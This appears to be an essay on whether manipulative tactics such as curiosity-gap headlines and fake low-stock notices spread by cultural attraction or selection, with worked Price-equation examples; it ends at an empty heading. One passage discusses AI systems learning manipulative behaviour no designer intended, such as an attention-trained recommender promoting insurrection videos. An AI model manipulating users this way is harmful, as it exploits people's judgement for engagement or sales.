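# Cultural attraction and the spread of manipulative tactics

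## Two explanations of why a manipulative tactic spreads

A curiosity-gap headline refers to a fact without stating it, so that readers have to click to learn it. Like many other tactics (recurring ways of influencing people, such as a sales move), it turns up on websites whose owners never agreed with one another to use it. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the change of ideas and practices as people pass them on, have two main explanations for this kind of recurrence. In cultural selection, people take up or keep some existing variants more often than others. In cultural attraction, an idea the French anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined in 1996, people with similar minds in similar situations tend to rebuild the same form, even when they copy badly. The choice between the two also bears on the philosophical question of whether a tactic can have the function of misleading people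 when nobody designed it for that.

### The headline and the stock notice

In *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, Scott takes a typical headline from a collection of clickbait, "Someone Calculated How Rich Harry Potter Was And The Answer is Surprising". Readers learn that a figure exists and that it will surprise them, but not what it is. Scott compares this with a Daily Mail headline about a lawsuit that J. K. Rowling won against a former assistant. Both headlines deal with popular culture, but the second tells readers who won and what the case was about, so they have little need of the article. Scott explains the pull of the first using George Loewenstein's account of curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. Clickbait writers help to open this gap by overusing definite expressions and superlatives, which prompt a reader to start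 a mental file on something while giving almost nothing to put in it.

The publisher of a clickbait headline earns money from advertisements on the linked page, so it profits from a click even if the article is poor. Scott followed a headline about 12 "mind-blowing" ways to eat polenta and found a list of fairly ordinary recipes. The evidence that this common formula works is mixed. In two studies, Molina and her co-authors found that clickbait headlines aroused no more curiosity than other headlines.

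The second case is false scarcity. A seller claims that only two of an item are left when there are plenty, and relies on buyers valuing scarce things more. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping websites and found 632 low-stock messages. They could show that 17 of these were false. On 16 sites a script lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and on the other the page generated a random number each time it loaded. The true count may well be higher, because the researchers excluded every site whose stock figure stayed the same between visits and so would have missed a shop that always displays the same invented number. Many of the 632 may also have been accurate. Eight of the 17 sites used a script from an outside supplier. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 18* describes one such product, a Shopify app that produces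 fake notices such as "Only 3 Left In Stock".

People often plan individual uses of a manipulative tactic. Peter Koechley, a founder of the viral-stories website Upworthy, described how its staff wrote 25 headlines for every item, cut the list to a few finalists and ran experiments to find the winner. A shop owner who installs an app that shows fake stock levels presumably knows what it is for. But nobody planned for so many writers and sellers, with no employer in common, to use nearly the same few forms.

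### Selection and attraction

The selection explanation has the same structure as Darwin's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* lists three requirements: there must be variants, such as different kayak designs; some variants must have a better chance than others of being preserved or multiplied; and people must copy them faithfully enough for later versions to resemble earlier ones. Suppose that writers try many kinds of headline and that those that leave out a key detail bring in more readers. Editors keep these and rivals copy them until the formula is everywhere. The great attraction of this explanation is that nobody involved has to understand why the formula works. Joseph Henrich's example of manioc illustrates this. Manioc is a starchy root that can release cyanide unless the cook processes it. The symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, and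 the bitter taste goes before the root is safe, so it is hard to see how one person could have worked out the procedure. People could still have arrived at it by gradually retaining better variants. A sales trick that closely fits buyers' weaknesses might have developed in the same way, without any seller having studied psychology.

On the attraction explanation, the fit comes from the people who pass the tactic on. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, learners rarely copy what they see accurately. They use it to make a version that suits their own interests, and where those interests are alike, they change it in similar ways. The versions then cluster around one form, the attractor. An attractor is only a statistical pattern and causes nothing; the causes, which may lie in people's minds or in their surroundings, are called factors of attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia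 of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who eats a slice of Victoria sponge, likes it, and bakes one at home from a recipe she already knew. The first cake caused the second, although she copied no recipe. Similarly, a seller who sees a rival's low-stock notice doesn't need to memorise its wording. He knows that people hurry to buy the last one of anything, so he will write a very similar notice from a vague memory of the rival's.

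The two answers can appeal to the same psychological fact, which makes them easy to confuse. If a folktale has settled into a memorable form, a selectionist would say that tellers hear several versions and choose the memorable one as their model. An attractionist would say that each teller rebuilds the tale, and that memory tends to change every rebuilt version in the direction of the same form. Curiosity could likewise shape headlines in two ways. It could lead an editor to keep one of two drafts, or it could lead a writer to delete the answer from her only draft because she imagines a reader's reaction. The published headline looks the same either way, so even strong evidence that clickbait exploits curiosity cannot tell us how clickbait spread. To find that out, researchers have to look at what people do when they pass a form on and what happens to its rivals. The Open Encyclopedia of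 Cognitive Science notes that most researchers now accept that both processes can operate. They disagree about how much each contributes.

### Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

From here on, manipulation means influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement rather than by giving reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulation by language models, gives much the same definition. No definition is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that nobody yet has a fully worked-out theory.

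Some writers include secrecy in their definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. There are good reasons to leave secrecy out. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, repeats the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. She is manipulating the buyers even if they know exactly what she is doing. Similarly, people often recognise clickbait and dislike it, but still want to click.

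The stock notice is easy to classify under the definition. It gives a buyer a reason to hurry if two items really are left, but if the warehouse is full, it gives no such reason and can work only by misleading. The headline is harder to classify because the promised fact does exist and may be on the page, so the answer depends on whether the reader has any reason to think it worth the click. When Ben Smith was editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, he wanted to keep the word "clickbait" for headlines that trick readers or don't deliver what they promise, and he denied that BuzzFeed published any. A curiosity-gap headline seems manipulative to the extent that readers click to relieve the discomfort of the gap rather than because the answer is worth knowing, and this will vary from one headline to the next.

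Many philosophers think a definition of manipulation should mention what the user of a tactic intends, which nothing so far has done. On Robert Noggle's influential account, a manipulator intends to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Klenk objects using the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and then installs whichever version sells more. The winning version may contain a dark pattern, which is a design that steers or deceives users for the business's benefit. The site's owner wanted sales and never thought about trickery, so on Noggle's account there is no manipulation, even though visitors were tricked.

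A definition of manipulation that ignores intention altogether covers too much. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a plain-language summary of the philosophical paper *Manipulative Machines*, gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very much like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong craving. The stranger's looks have bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him, since the effect on Daniel is not why the stranger looks that way. The summary therefore defines manipulative behaviour as behaviour that tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and that is there partly because of this tendency. Klenk's account is similar. He asks why a means of influence came into use, and where there is no intention to inspect, he looks at the function of the means. If its function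 is something other than to reveal reasons to people, he counts the influence as manipulative.

On views like these, whether a tactic is manipulative depends on its function rather than the user's intention. A tactic that exists because it misleads people is therefore manipulative even if the person using it doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

### Selected function and the challenge from attraction

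Hearts pump blood and make throbbing sounds, but only the pumping is their function. *Function and Teleology* describes one explanation, which philosophers call the etiological view because it looks to causal history. On this view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped, and the noise was a side effect of the pumping. More generally, the selected function of a type of thing is the effect for which a selection process kept it over its rivals.

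A tactic's selected function depends on why it was kept in the past, so its present effects don't settle what that function is. A headline that leaves out the answer may draw more clicks, and it is also shorter than one that includes it. If editors had kept the formula only because it fitted on a narrow phone screen, saving space would be its selected function, and the extra clicks would be a side effect, like the throbbing of the heart.

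Attraction now makes trouble. The argument runs as follows:

1. A tactic has a selected function only if some process kept it in preference to rivals because of an effect it had.
2. The tactic became common through attraction. People rebuilt it over and over, and no process kept it in preference to rivals.
3. So the tactic has no selected function, and misleading people cannot be its selected function.

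The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it must challenge a premise or limit what the conclusion shows. The second premise is empirical, and it may hold for stock notices but not headlines, or for one decade but not the next. It is also a strong claim, because it rules out any contribution from selection. If sellers kept rebuilding the stock notice but also dropped other notices that hurried fewer buyers, the stock notice has a selected function, however much they rebuilt it.

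The first premise, about what functions require, follows from the definition of a selected function, so no survey of headlines could overturn it. It is still an open question whether selected functions are the only ones that matter here. On a wider notion of function, an effect of earlier items can give a type its function by causing people to keep producing it, with or without copying. Someone who holds this wider notion could accept the whole argument and still maintain that the tactic has the function of misleading people. The condition in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* allows this, because it requires only that the tendency to bypass reasoning be part of the explanation, not that the explanation be selection.

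Even if the argument succeeds, it matters only for people who use a tactic innocently and who acquired it by reconstruction. It might clear a young reporter who writes headlines the way headlines seem to be written, with no thought of misleading anybody. It doesn't clear a seller who lies about his stock to hurry people, since he is manipulating them whatever the history of the trick. It doesn't clear Klenk's website owner either, because an A/B test that installs the winner is itself a small selection process.

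This difficulty is greater for AI systems, because there is no agreement that they intend anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing an intention to a system based on its designer, its user, the purpose of the product or the foreseeable effects, but concedes that this gets complicated once a system acts independently of its designer. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), systems may learn manipulative behaviour that no designer intended. Intention can also be defined by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is why it chose one policy over another. The practical test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain to occur anyway. This test requires no claims about minds, though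 one still has to find out what the system would have done.

An account based on function would not require us to settle any of this, if the tactic has the right kind of history. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* imagines an Instagram algorithm that its engineer built to suggest things of interest. The algorithm ends up showing people videos urging insurrection because viewers, including disgusted ones, keep watching. Its training picked out whatever held attention, which looks a lot like selection. A chatbot that writes "only two left" because such phrases are common in the human text it learned from is closer to the young reporter.

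## How cultural attraction makes the same tactic reappear

A young reporter who writes headlines in the usual style has read thousands of them but could recite very few. He works from a general idea of what a headline is like, much of which his own mind has supplied. Sperber built his theory of culture around what the mind does between taking something in and producing something new.

### Chains of ideas and public productions

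Sperber (1986), in *Issues in the Ontology of Culture*, proposed studying culture the way epidemiologists study disease. An epidemic consists of many individual cases, so an epidemiologist needs to know what the disease does inside one body. An "epidemiology of ideas" likewise draws on the psychology of individuals. The approach is also called the epidemiology of representations, where a mental representation is anything a mind holds about the world, such as a belief, a memory of a story or the knowledge of how to do something.

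Sperber uses the example of marriage, which anthropologists had repeatedly failed to define in a way that covers every society. He suggested that two people are married when the idea that they are married has spread to the people local custom requires, perhaps the couple and a priest. On this view, culture consists of the ideas spread through a population and the things people do and make because of them. By the same reasoning, "the curiosity-gap headline" refers to many headlines on many pages, and many ideas in writers' heads about how to write one, rather than to a single thing.

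These ideas and productions cause one another in turn. Heintz (2018), in *Cultural Attraction Theory*, describes how the links alternate, and a folktale shows it well:

1. A woman remembers a tale.
2. She tells it, which puts words into the surroundings where other people can hear them.
3. Each listener interprets the words and works out what happened and why it matters.
4. Each listener stores some of this in memory.
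5. Months later one of them recalls the tale and tells it in words of his own.

The listeners get only the woman's words, and they have to rebuild the story from what they already know about wolves, grandmothers and people with bad intentions. They are usually not trying to preserve it. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, points out that culture travels largely through communication, argument and judgements about whom to trust, and that faithful reproduction may not be the purpose of any of these.

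How much people rebuild depends on what they want. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, contrast a child learning to tie her shoes with an experienced cook trying out a recipe. The child does best to imitate every movement, whereas the cook adapts the dish to his own taste from the start. People can also copy one part of a thing and rebuild another. A child who hears an adult say "what a nice dog!" can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but can't observe its meaning. She has to infer that it applies to all dogs, including those that look nothing like this one, but not to cats.

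Sometimes an earlier item triggers a later one but hardly serves as a model for it. Claidière and colleagues compare such cases to contagious laughter, where one person's laugh sets off another's without teaching the second person how to laugh. A rival's low-stock notice could prompt a seller to post one in the same way.

### How a form survives without faithful copying

If every teller changed a tale at random, it would probably fall apart after a few dozen tellings. Claidière and colleagues describe two ways a tale could survive being changed. First, people might hear several versions and average them, or all prefer to learn from the same tellers, so that individual errors largely cancel out or fail to spread. Second, people might tend to make the same changes, in which case the changes themselves would keep the tale stable.

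A badly told story illustrates the second possibility. The storyteller muddles the order of events and leaves out the wolf's motive. Heintz suggests that his listeners assume he had something worth telling, so they look for the interesting story behind the muddle, and a listener who retells it is likely to tell it better. In a similar example from Heintz, Christine teaches Pierre to make boeuf bourguignon and puts in too much salt. Pierre shares the local taste for milder food, so his stew is closer to the usual one than to hers. In both cases, perfect copying would have preserved the mistake. Students likewise preserve the standard spelling of a word when they correct a lecturer's error in their notes instead of copying it from the board.

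Sperber used this kind of case against the theory of memes. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases and fashions are replicators, things that make copies of themselves as genes do, and that the memes best at getting copied take over. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that a causal chain can lead from one item to a very similar one without the second having inherited its features from the first. By this argument, people can get similar ideas from one another without the ideas being replicators.

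In *Cultural selection*, Lewens gives the example of a baker who matches a friend's cake. The baker could copy each of the friend's actions, or copy an explanation of the recipe. But if the two have similar tastes and training, he could match the cake just as well after a glance, using what he already knew about baking. A copied gene gets its sequence from the original, unit by unit. The baker who only glanced supplied most of the detail himself, so the resemblance between the cakes doesn't show that anything replicated.

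One way to tell copying from reconstruction is to look at details that serve no purpose. If twenty shops display a stock notice with the same misspelling, somebody copied it, but copying is only one of several explanations if they each tell buyers in different words that time is running out. The objection therefore rules out inferring replication from similarity alone, without proving that replication is rare. *The Trouble with Memes* makes the stronger claim that high-fidelity transmission of culture is the exception. That may well be true of stories and beliefs, but it is much less convincing for software. Shops that install the same script for fake stock counts are clearly replicating it, and reconstruction can explain only how the person who wrote it came up with the idea.

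### Attractors and the causes behind them

An attractor is a summary of many cases, but the word misleads people because it suggests something that pulls. Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, compare an attractor to life expectancy. A life expectancy of 80 years summarises how long many people live and doesn't cause anyone's death. Similarly, the standard version of Little Red Riding Hood is a summary that nobody has ever told. We arrive at it by ignoring differences between versions, such as the girl carrying butter in Perrault's and wine in the Grimms'. How many differences to ignore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether local wildlife affects folktales has to record which animal the villain is in each version, but someone interested only in the plot can leave it out.

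Some factors of attraction are psychological. Claidière and colleagues explain that when children learn the word "red", human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out. This draws their idea of a typical red towards the same shade, so it isn't just an average of the things they have heard people call red. Other factors are ecological, meaning that they lie outside the person's mind. People in places without clay don't make pots, and a story that is hard to remember can survive once there is writing.

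A factor may be at work almost everywhere, as colour vision is, or only in one place. As an example of a local factor, Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe a football team whose players know their own strengths and weaknesses and settle into tactics that suit them. A factor may also be natural or produced by earlier culture. Reading, for example, is a psychological skill, but people have it only because other people invented writing and schools.

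Both psychological and ecological factors could explain why the curiosity-gap headline keeps reappearing. The dislike of unanswered questions is psychological and probably very widespread. A newsroom's shared sense of what makes a good headline is also psychological, but local. The ecological factors include the width of a phone screen and an advertising market that pays for visits, both of which people created quite recently. Such a list is easy to draw up, but it explains nothing until somebody shows that these factors changed what writers wrote.

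Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, distinguishes factors that affect what people learn from factors that affect which of the things they have learned they choose to do. His example, taken from Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a tight braid at the back, which the Qing dynasty made compulsory in China on pain of death. Men who wore it knew other haircuts and chose this one to avoid execution, not because they had misremembered another style. A reporter whose editor insists on curiosity-gap headlines faces a milder form of the same pressure. He may write them even though he finds them silly and knows how to write a plain one.

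### Selection as one form of attraction

Sperber partly presented attraction and selection as competing explanations, but in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (1996) he already described his model of attraction as the more general of the two. Claidière and colleagues build on this to argue that selection is a special case of attraction.

Their argument starts from a population of items of different types, such as two pronunciations of a word. Each item can affect how many items of each type there are soon after. Suppose items affect almost only the numbers of their own type, so that people who hear one pronunciation then use it and hardly ever the other. Each type then has something like a birth rate, and the type with the highest rate takes over. This is Darwinian selection, and the few exceptions are equivalent to mutations.

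Now suppose that items of one type often give rise to items of the other. Claidière and colleagues imagine English speakers borrowing the Latin word "data". People who hear it with a Latin-sounding first vowel often say "day-ta" themselves, because this fits the sounds of English better, and people who hear "day-ta" seldom change it back. "Day-ta" becomes the more common form even if neither pronunciation is better at producing copies of itself. Some types can gain on others through selection or through this kind of conversion, and Claidière and colleagues call whatever produces such gains "attraction". In their view, the question for any particular custom is how much of its attraction, if any, is due to selection.

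This theory stretches the meaning of "attraction", which, as Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) note in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, now covers every instance of cultural change. A headline formula that spreads because editors copy it unaltered from the most popular website counts as attraction in this wide sense, but not in the narrower sense, which requires people to alter what they pass on. The wide sense can't help us determine whether clickbait spread by attraction or by selection, because it counts either process as attraction.

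Buskell found that the word "attractor" has a similar problem. Writers on the subject have used it for at least four things:

- a pattern in the way individuals alter what they learn;
- a point around which the versions cluster;
- a version that is becoming relatively more common;
- an equilibrium at which the mix of versions settles.

If nothing else affects what people learn, these may coincide. They can differ when people are also selective about whom they learn from. Suppose that writers left to themselves tend to cut the answer out of a headline, but nearly all of them learn from one admired newspaper that always gives the answer. Their alterations favour the curiosity gap, but the headlines they publish may cluster much closer to the newspaper's style. Curiosity-gap headlines could still be becoming more common, from a very low level, and the mix might finally settle with both kinds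 in regular use. Buskell bases this point on a numerical model of smoking habits, in which a population can end up smoking an amount far from those towards which individuals alter what they learn.

So calling clickbait an attractor is ambiguous. In the third sense, it means only that clickbait is relatively more common than it used to be, which every selectionist would accept. The first sense is the only one that describes how writers treat what they have read, and it is the one that matters in a dispute about whether they copied it or rebuilt it.

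### Whether the theory is empty

Lewens complains that the cultural attraction framework is "so capacious" that almost any episode would be consistent with it. He was discussing a study that asked whether changes in Renaissance portraits were consistent with attraction. He thought the answer had to be yes, because if the portraits had changed in the opposite direction, some other factor would have explained it.

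Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply to a related charge, that the theory is circular because it explains why forms are common by calling them attractors. They compare this with an old complaint about natural selection. The philosopher Karl Popper worried that if the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive, then "survival of the fittest" explains nothing. Biologists answer by saying which trait helped which animal under which conditions, and any such claim could turn out to be false. In the same way, someone who calls a form an attractor must still give a testable explanation of what makes people alter their versions toward that form.

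Scott-Phillips and colleagues' own example is the belief that genetically modified food is dangerous, which is widespread although there is no scientific evidence of a health risk. The proposed factor is a natural tendency to think of living things as having inner essences and purposes, which genetic modification seems to interfere with. This is a substantive psychological claim and might be wrong. They acknowledge that researchers proposed it after seeing the opposition it explains. That supports the claim less than a successful prediction would, because psychologists could probably have found a natural tendency to explain enthusiasm for modified food as well.

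The reply works for particular explanations, and Lewens would largely agree with it, since he holds that these explanations become informative once someone names the factors. But it doesn't defend the framework itself, which is still hard to refute. Heintz concedes this when he calls attraction theory a framework that provides little information about the causes of any specific cultural phenomenon. That is fine if the framework helps people look in useful places, but it means nobody can support a claim about clickbait by appealing to the theory in general.

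Lewens would also limit the term "attraction" to the facts that make a community more likely to produce some variants than others, and would deal separately with why some people's variants serve as models for everyone else. This usage seems better for tactics, because evidence could then contradict the claim that clickbait spread by attraction.

### Whose biases do the work

The distinction between audience and teller hardly matters for a folktale, because the same person is first one and then the other. A listener who likes a clever twist remembers it and includes it when she tells the story herself, so her taste as a listener directly shapes her version.

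Most people who read headlines never write one, so the chain that began with the writer's idea ends with them. Likewise, buyers who hurry because of a stock notice don't then post their own. Readers' curiosity can explain why a headline gets clicks, and buyers' anxiety can explain why a notice sells shoes. This explains why the tactics succeed but not yet why anyone uses them, because the people who choose these tactics are not the people whose curiosity or anxiety makes them work.

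Cultural attraction theory is about the people who rebuild a cultural item, and for headlines those people are the writers. A bias in readers is therefore a factor of attraction for headlines only if something makes it influence the writers. This is easy to miss, because a well-established bias in readers is a psychological factor, the kind of factor the theory requires.

Producers of a manipulative tactic don't need to share the weakness it exploits. Claidière and colleagues mention that fishermen use hooks suited to the fish in their own waters. These hooks come partly from trial and error and partly from people imagining how a hook of a certain size and shape would behave. The fish's appetite influences the hook's design even though the maker doesn't share it. Similarly, a seller who never falls for "only two left" can still foresee that other people will.

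Ordinary conversation lies somewhere between the folktale and the hook. Almost everyone has waited for the answer after a friend said "you'll never guess who I saw today", and has made someone else wait in the same way. A headline writer has done both since childhood, so she can know a good deal about how a withheld answer affects people before she sees any traffic figures.

### Three routes to a curiosity-gap headline

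Readers' curiosity could come to shape what writers write in at least three ways. Writers may share that curiosity, or know of it from ordinary life, and think of the tactic on their own. They may each learn from the results of their own work, or they may copy variants that have succeeded. To illustrate all three, suppose council workers have cleared out a storeroom and found a violin worth a fortune, and the obvious headline is "Council workers find rare violin in storeroom".

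The same tactic can reappear because writers invent it independently. Suppose a writer on a small website, with no figures on who reads what, drafts a headline about a violin that council workers found in an old storeroom. She expects readers to learn about the violin from the headline and move on, so she changes it to "Council workers opened an old storeroom and couldn't believe what they found". In another city, a writer who has never seen her site does the same to a story about a lottery ticket. The two headlines are alike because the writers have similar minds, similar experience of gossip and a similar wish for readers. The success of earlier headlines played no part.

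A tactic can therefore become common by this route without working, as long as writers expect it to work. Molina and her co-authors found that clickbait headlines aroused no more curiosity than others. That is hard to explain if the formula spread because of its effect on readers, but it is consistent with writers having arrived at the formula by imagining an effect and never checking.

When writers learn from results, readers influence what they write. The website now shows its staff how many people click on each story. Our writer tries a plain headline one day and a mysterious one the next, notices that the mysterious ones get more clicks, and writes more of them. Her colleagues may arrive at the same habit through their own trials, without copying her. None of them has to understand curiosity, because they can see in the click counts what they previously had to imagine. Researchers call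 this process guided variation, in which individuals use trial and error to improve what they have learned and then pass on the improved version.

Researchers disagree about whether guided variation is a kind of attraction. Claidière and colleagues include it among the constructive processes that produce attraction. Buskell thinks attraction theorists should keep it separate, because in guided variation someone learns a form accurately and changes it afterwards, whereas reconstruction happens during learning. For the history of a tactic, this classification matters less than whether writers respond to feedback. If the mysterious headlines had failed, the writer who was learning from results would have given them up, but the writer without figures would have kept using them.

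The last route, the copying of successes, is the usual form of cultural selection, and it doesn't require anyone to change their habits. Some writers have always preferred plain headlines and others mysterious ones. New writers and rival sites imitate the headlines on most-read lists. The proportion of mysterious headlines rises because they attract more imitators.

So only unaided invention is attraction without feedback from success. The three routes should also leave different traces:

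| | What changes | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided invention | Writers alter headlines as they compose them | The formula in the first drafts of people who have no traffic figures, in varied wording |
| Learning from results | Each writer's habits shift over time | Novices who start out plain; habits that follow the figures, even false ones |
| Copying of successes | The mix of headlines, through which ones people imitate | Pointless details that spread along with the formula |

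The last line of the table holds because an imitator often doesn't know why a headline succeeded. If the most-read story began with "You won't believe", he will probably copy those words as well as leave out the answer. A writer who works from her own idea of suspense has no reason to choose the same phrase.

Real newsrooms surely combine the routes. At Upworthy, someone had to think up the 25 headlines for each item, and tests then determined which ones readers saw. Staff who watched the tests presumably learned from them, and other websites could copy the winners. An editor's rule may make the formula's origin even harder to trace. If every reporter writes curiosity-gap headlines because the style guide requires them, we can learn little about that origin from the reporters' own minds, and we have to ask how the editor came to write the rule.

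Some of these routes are also more practical for some sellers than for others. A small shop may have too few visitors for its owner to learn whether a stock notice makes any difference, but the owner can easily think of the notice or install someone else's. A company that supplies the same notice to thousands of shops could measure its effect fairly precisely. The same words on two product pages may therefore have come from a seller's hunch in one case and a long series of tests in the other.

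This matters for the argument against selected functions, which assumed that no process had kept the tactic in preference to its rivals. Inventing the tactic unaided is consistent with that assumption, but copying successful examples contradicts it. Learning from results puts it in doubt, since a writer who drops her plain headlines after looking at the figures has kept one variant over another because of its effect on readers.

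## What formal models say about attraction and selection

Writers in one newsroom may invent a tactic, learn from their own results and copy other people's successes in the same month, so it would help to know how much each adds to the tactic's rise. Biologists face a similar question. An animal population can become taller because tall animals have more young, or because the young grow taller than their parents did. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change, and researchers have since applied it to culture.

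### The Price equation

Give every item in a population a number, z, for some feature of interest. For headlines, let z be 1 if the headline uses the curiosity gap and 0 if it is plain, so that the average of z is the share of curiosity-gap headlines. Let w be the number of new headlines that an existing headline gives rise to, and let Δz be the average difference in z between that headline and the new ones. Writing w̄ for the average of w, the equation is:

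change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive when writers copy curiosity-gap headlines more often than plain ones, and zero when they copy both equally often. The alteration term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average change from a headline to its successors, weighted by the number of successors. It is zero when everyone copies faithfully. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, point out that the equation requires no assumptions about how accurately people copy or whether ideas come in separate units. Researchers can therefore use it whether they think people mostly rebuild what they learn or mostly copy it.

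Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, warns that the covariance term corresponds only roughly to selection, and the alteration term only roughly to attraction. The alteration term measures transformation alone if selection is very weak and doesn't depend on how common a variant is. Otherwise other things affect it, such as changes in the environment. Mesoudi illustrates this with genes. If z is fitness itself, the covariance term can never be negative, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. When a population of animals loses fitness, as sometimes happens, the alteration term must therefore be negative, even though genes copy very accurately.

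### A worked example

Suppose that 20 out of 100 headlines use the curiosity gap. Writers copy each of these twice and each plain headline once, without altering any. This produces 40 new curiosity-gap headlines and 80 new plain ones, so 40 out of 120, or one third, now use the gap. In the equation, the alteration term is zero, w̄ is 1.2 and Cov(w, z) is 0.16, which gives a rise of 0.16/1.2 = 0.133, or about 13 percentage points.

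Now suppose writers copy every headline exactly once, but rewrite one plain headline in six so that it withholds the answer. About 13 of the 80 plain headlines change, so the share of headlines that withhold the answer again rises from 20% to one third. This time the covariance term is zero, and the alteration term accounts for the entire increase of about 13 points. It is impossible to tell from the two shares alone which process caused the increase.

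The two processes come apart if they continue at the same rates:

| Round | Selection: gap headlines copied twice as often | Attraction: one plain headline in six rewritten | Attraction, starting from no gap headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% | 42% |

Under selection, the rise of curiosity-gap headlines depends on both how many there are to copy and how many plain headlines are left to displace. Under attraction, it depends only on how many plain headlines are left to rewrite, so it slows down from the start. If there are no curiosity-gap headlines, selection has no effect because there are none to copy, whereas rewriting produces some in the first round. Somebody therefore has to come up with a tactic before selection can spread it. A very small amount of rewriting would be enough to introduce the tactic,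 and selection could then account for nearly all of its spread.

The example also shows why Mesoudi's warning matters. If writers copy curiosity-gap headlines twice as often and also rewrite one in six of the plain headlines they copy, the share of curiosity-gap headlines goes from 20% to 44%. The covariance term still accounts for 13 points of this increase. The alteration term now accounts for only 11, even though writers rewrite plain headlines at the same rate, because plain headlines make up a smaller part of what they copy.

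To use the equation on real headlines, we would have to know which earlier headline each new one came from. The equation separates how many descendants an item has from how closely they resemble it, and Lewens argues that this is hard to do in culture. Suppose a reporter starts from last week's plain headline about a lottery ticket, remembers a teasing headline she saw that morning, and takes the answer out. She has altered her source if the parent is last week's headline, but copied it if the parent is the one she saw that morning. The same act therefore belongs in a different term of the equation depending on which parent we choose, and the reporter may not know which is right.

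Learning from results raises a similar problem. A writer who looks at her click counts may gradually give up plain headlines for mysterious ones. If the items in the population are headlines, this change belongs in the covariance term, because her mysterious headlines have had more successors than her plain ones. If the items are writers, it belongs in the alteration term, because one writer has changed her habits. Both choices are valid, so a claim that a tactic spread "mainly by selection" means little unless we know what the items were.

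### Strong attraction and the final outcome

Henrich and Boyd took Sperber to hold that strong attraction overwhelms any effect of selection, and they built a model in which almost the opposite happens. Each person in the model has an idea with a value between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, people at 0 think the Moon is a conscious being with goals and moods, and people at 1 think it is a big rock. Someone in between might think the Moon moves by physical laws but changes colour with its mood. People find such mixtures odd, so a learner who meets one infers something closer to one of the two pure views, depending on which side of a dividing line the mixture falls. Learners also slightly prefer to learn from people whose ideas are nearer to 1.

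In their simulation, 200 people start with ideas spread evenly over the whole range, and the dividing line is at 0.6. Each learner moves halfway from the idea she observes to the attractor on that side of the line, either 0 or 1. Someone who learns from a person at 0.4 therefore ends up at 0.2, and the person who learns from her ends up at 0.1. Within a few rounds nearly everyone is very close to 0 or 1. Attraction then has no further effect, because no learner infers an idea on the other side of the line. Selection, the preference in choosing whom to learn from, continues. It is weak, because a person at 1 is only 5% more likely to be chosen than a person at 0, but it eventually brings the population to 1, even though about 60% of people started on the other side. Henrich and Boyd derive an approximation for this phase, which is the standard equation for competing replicators. It predicts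 that the share of people at 1 takes around 70 rounds to rise from 40% to 95%. In small populations, or with even weaker selection, chance can send everyone to 0 instead.

Attraction thus determines which ideas are available, and selection determines which of them prevails. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Sperber's own account, attraction is probabilistic. People tend to alter an idea in one direction, but any one person may alter it in another. When Claidière and Sperber modelled attraction this way, both selection and attraction affected the final outcome.

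Suppose, in a variation on the headline example, that writers again copy curiosity-gap headlines twice as often as plain ones, but put the answer back in a quarter of the copies. As long as there are some curiosity-gap headlines to begin with, their share settles at 50%. If writers copied them three times as often as plain ones, the share would settle at about 63%. If writers still copied them twice as often but put the answer back half the time, the tactic would slowly die out. Both selection and attraction therefore affect the result. Henrich and Boyd's result reappears as a limiting case. If writers restored the answer in only one copy in a thousand, selection would take the tactic's share to 99.8%.

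Which assumption is better therefore depends on how easily people switch from one form to the other. A reporter can read a teasing headline and write a plain one soon after, so Claidière and Sperber's assumption seems much more realistic for headlines. A shop owner who installs a script for fake stock counts doesn't usually turn it into an honest one by accident, so Henrich and Boyd's model may be close enough in that case.

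### Inaccurate copying and selection

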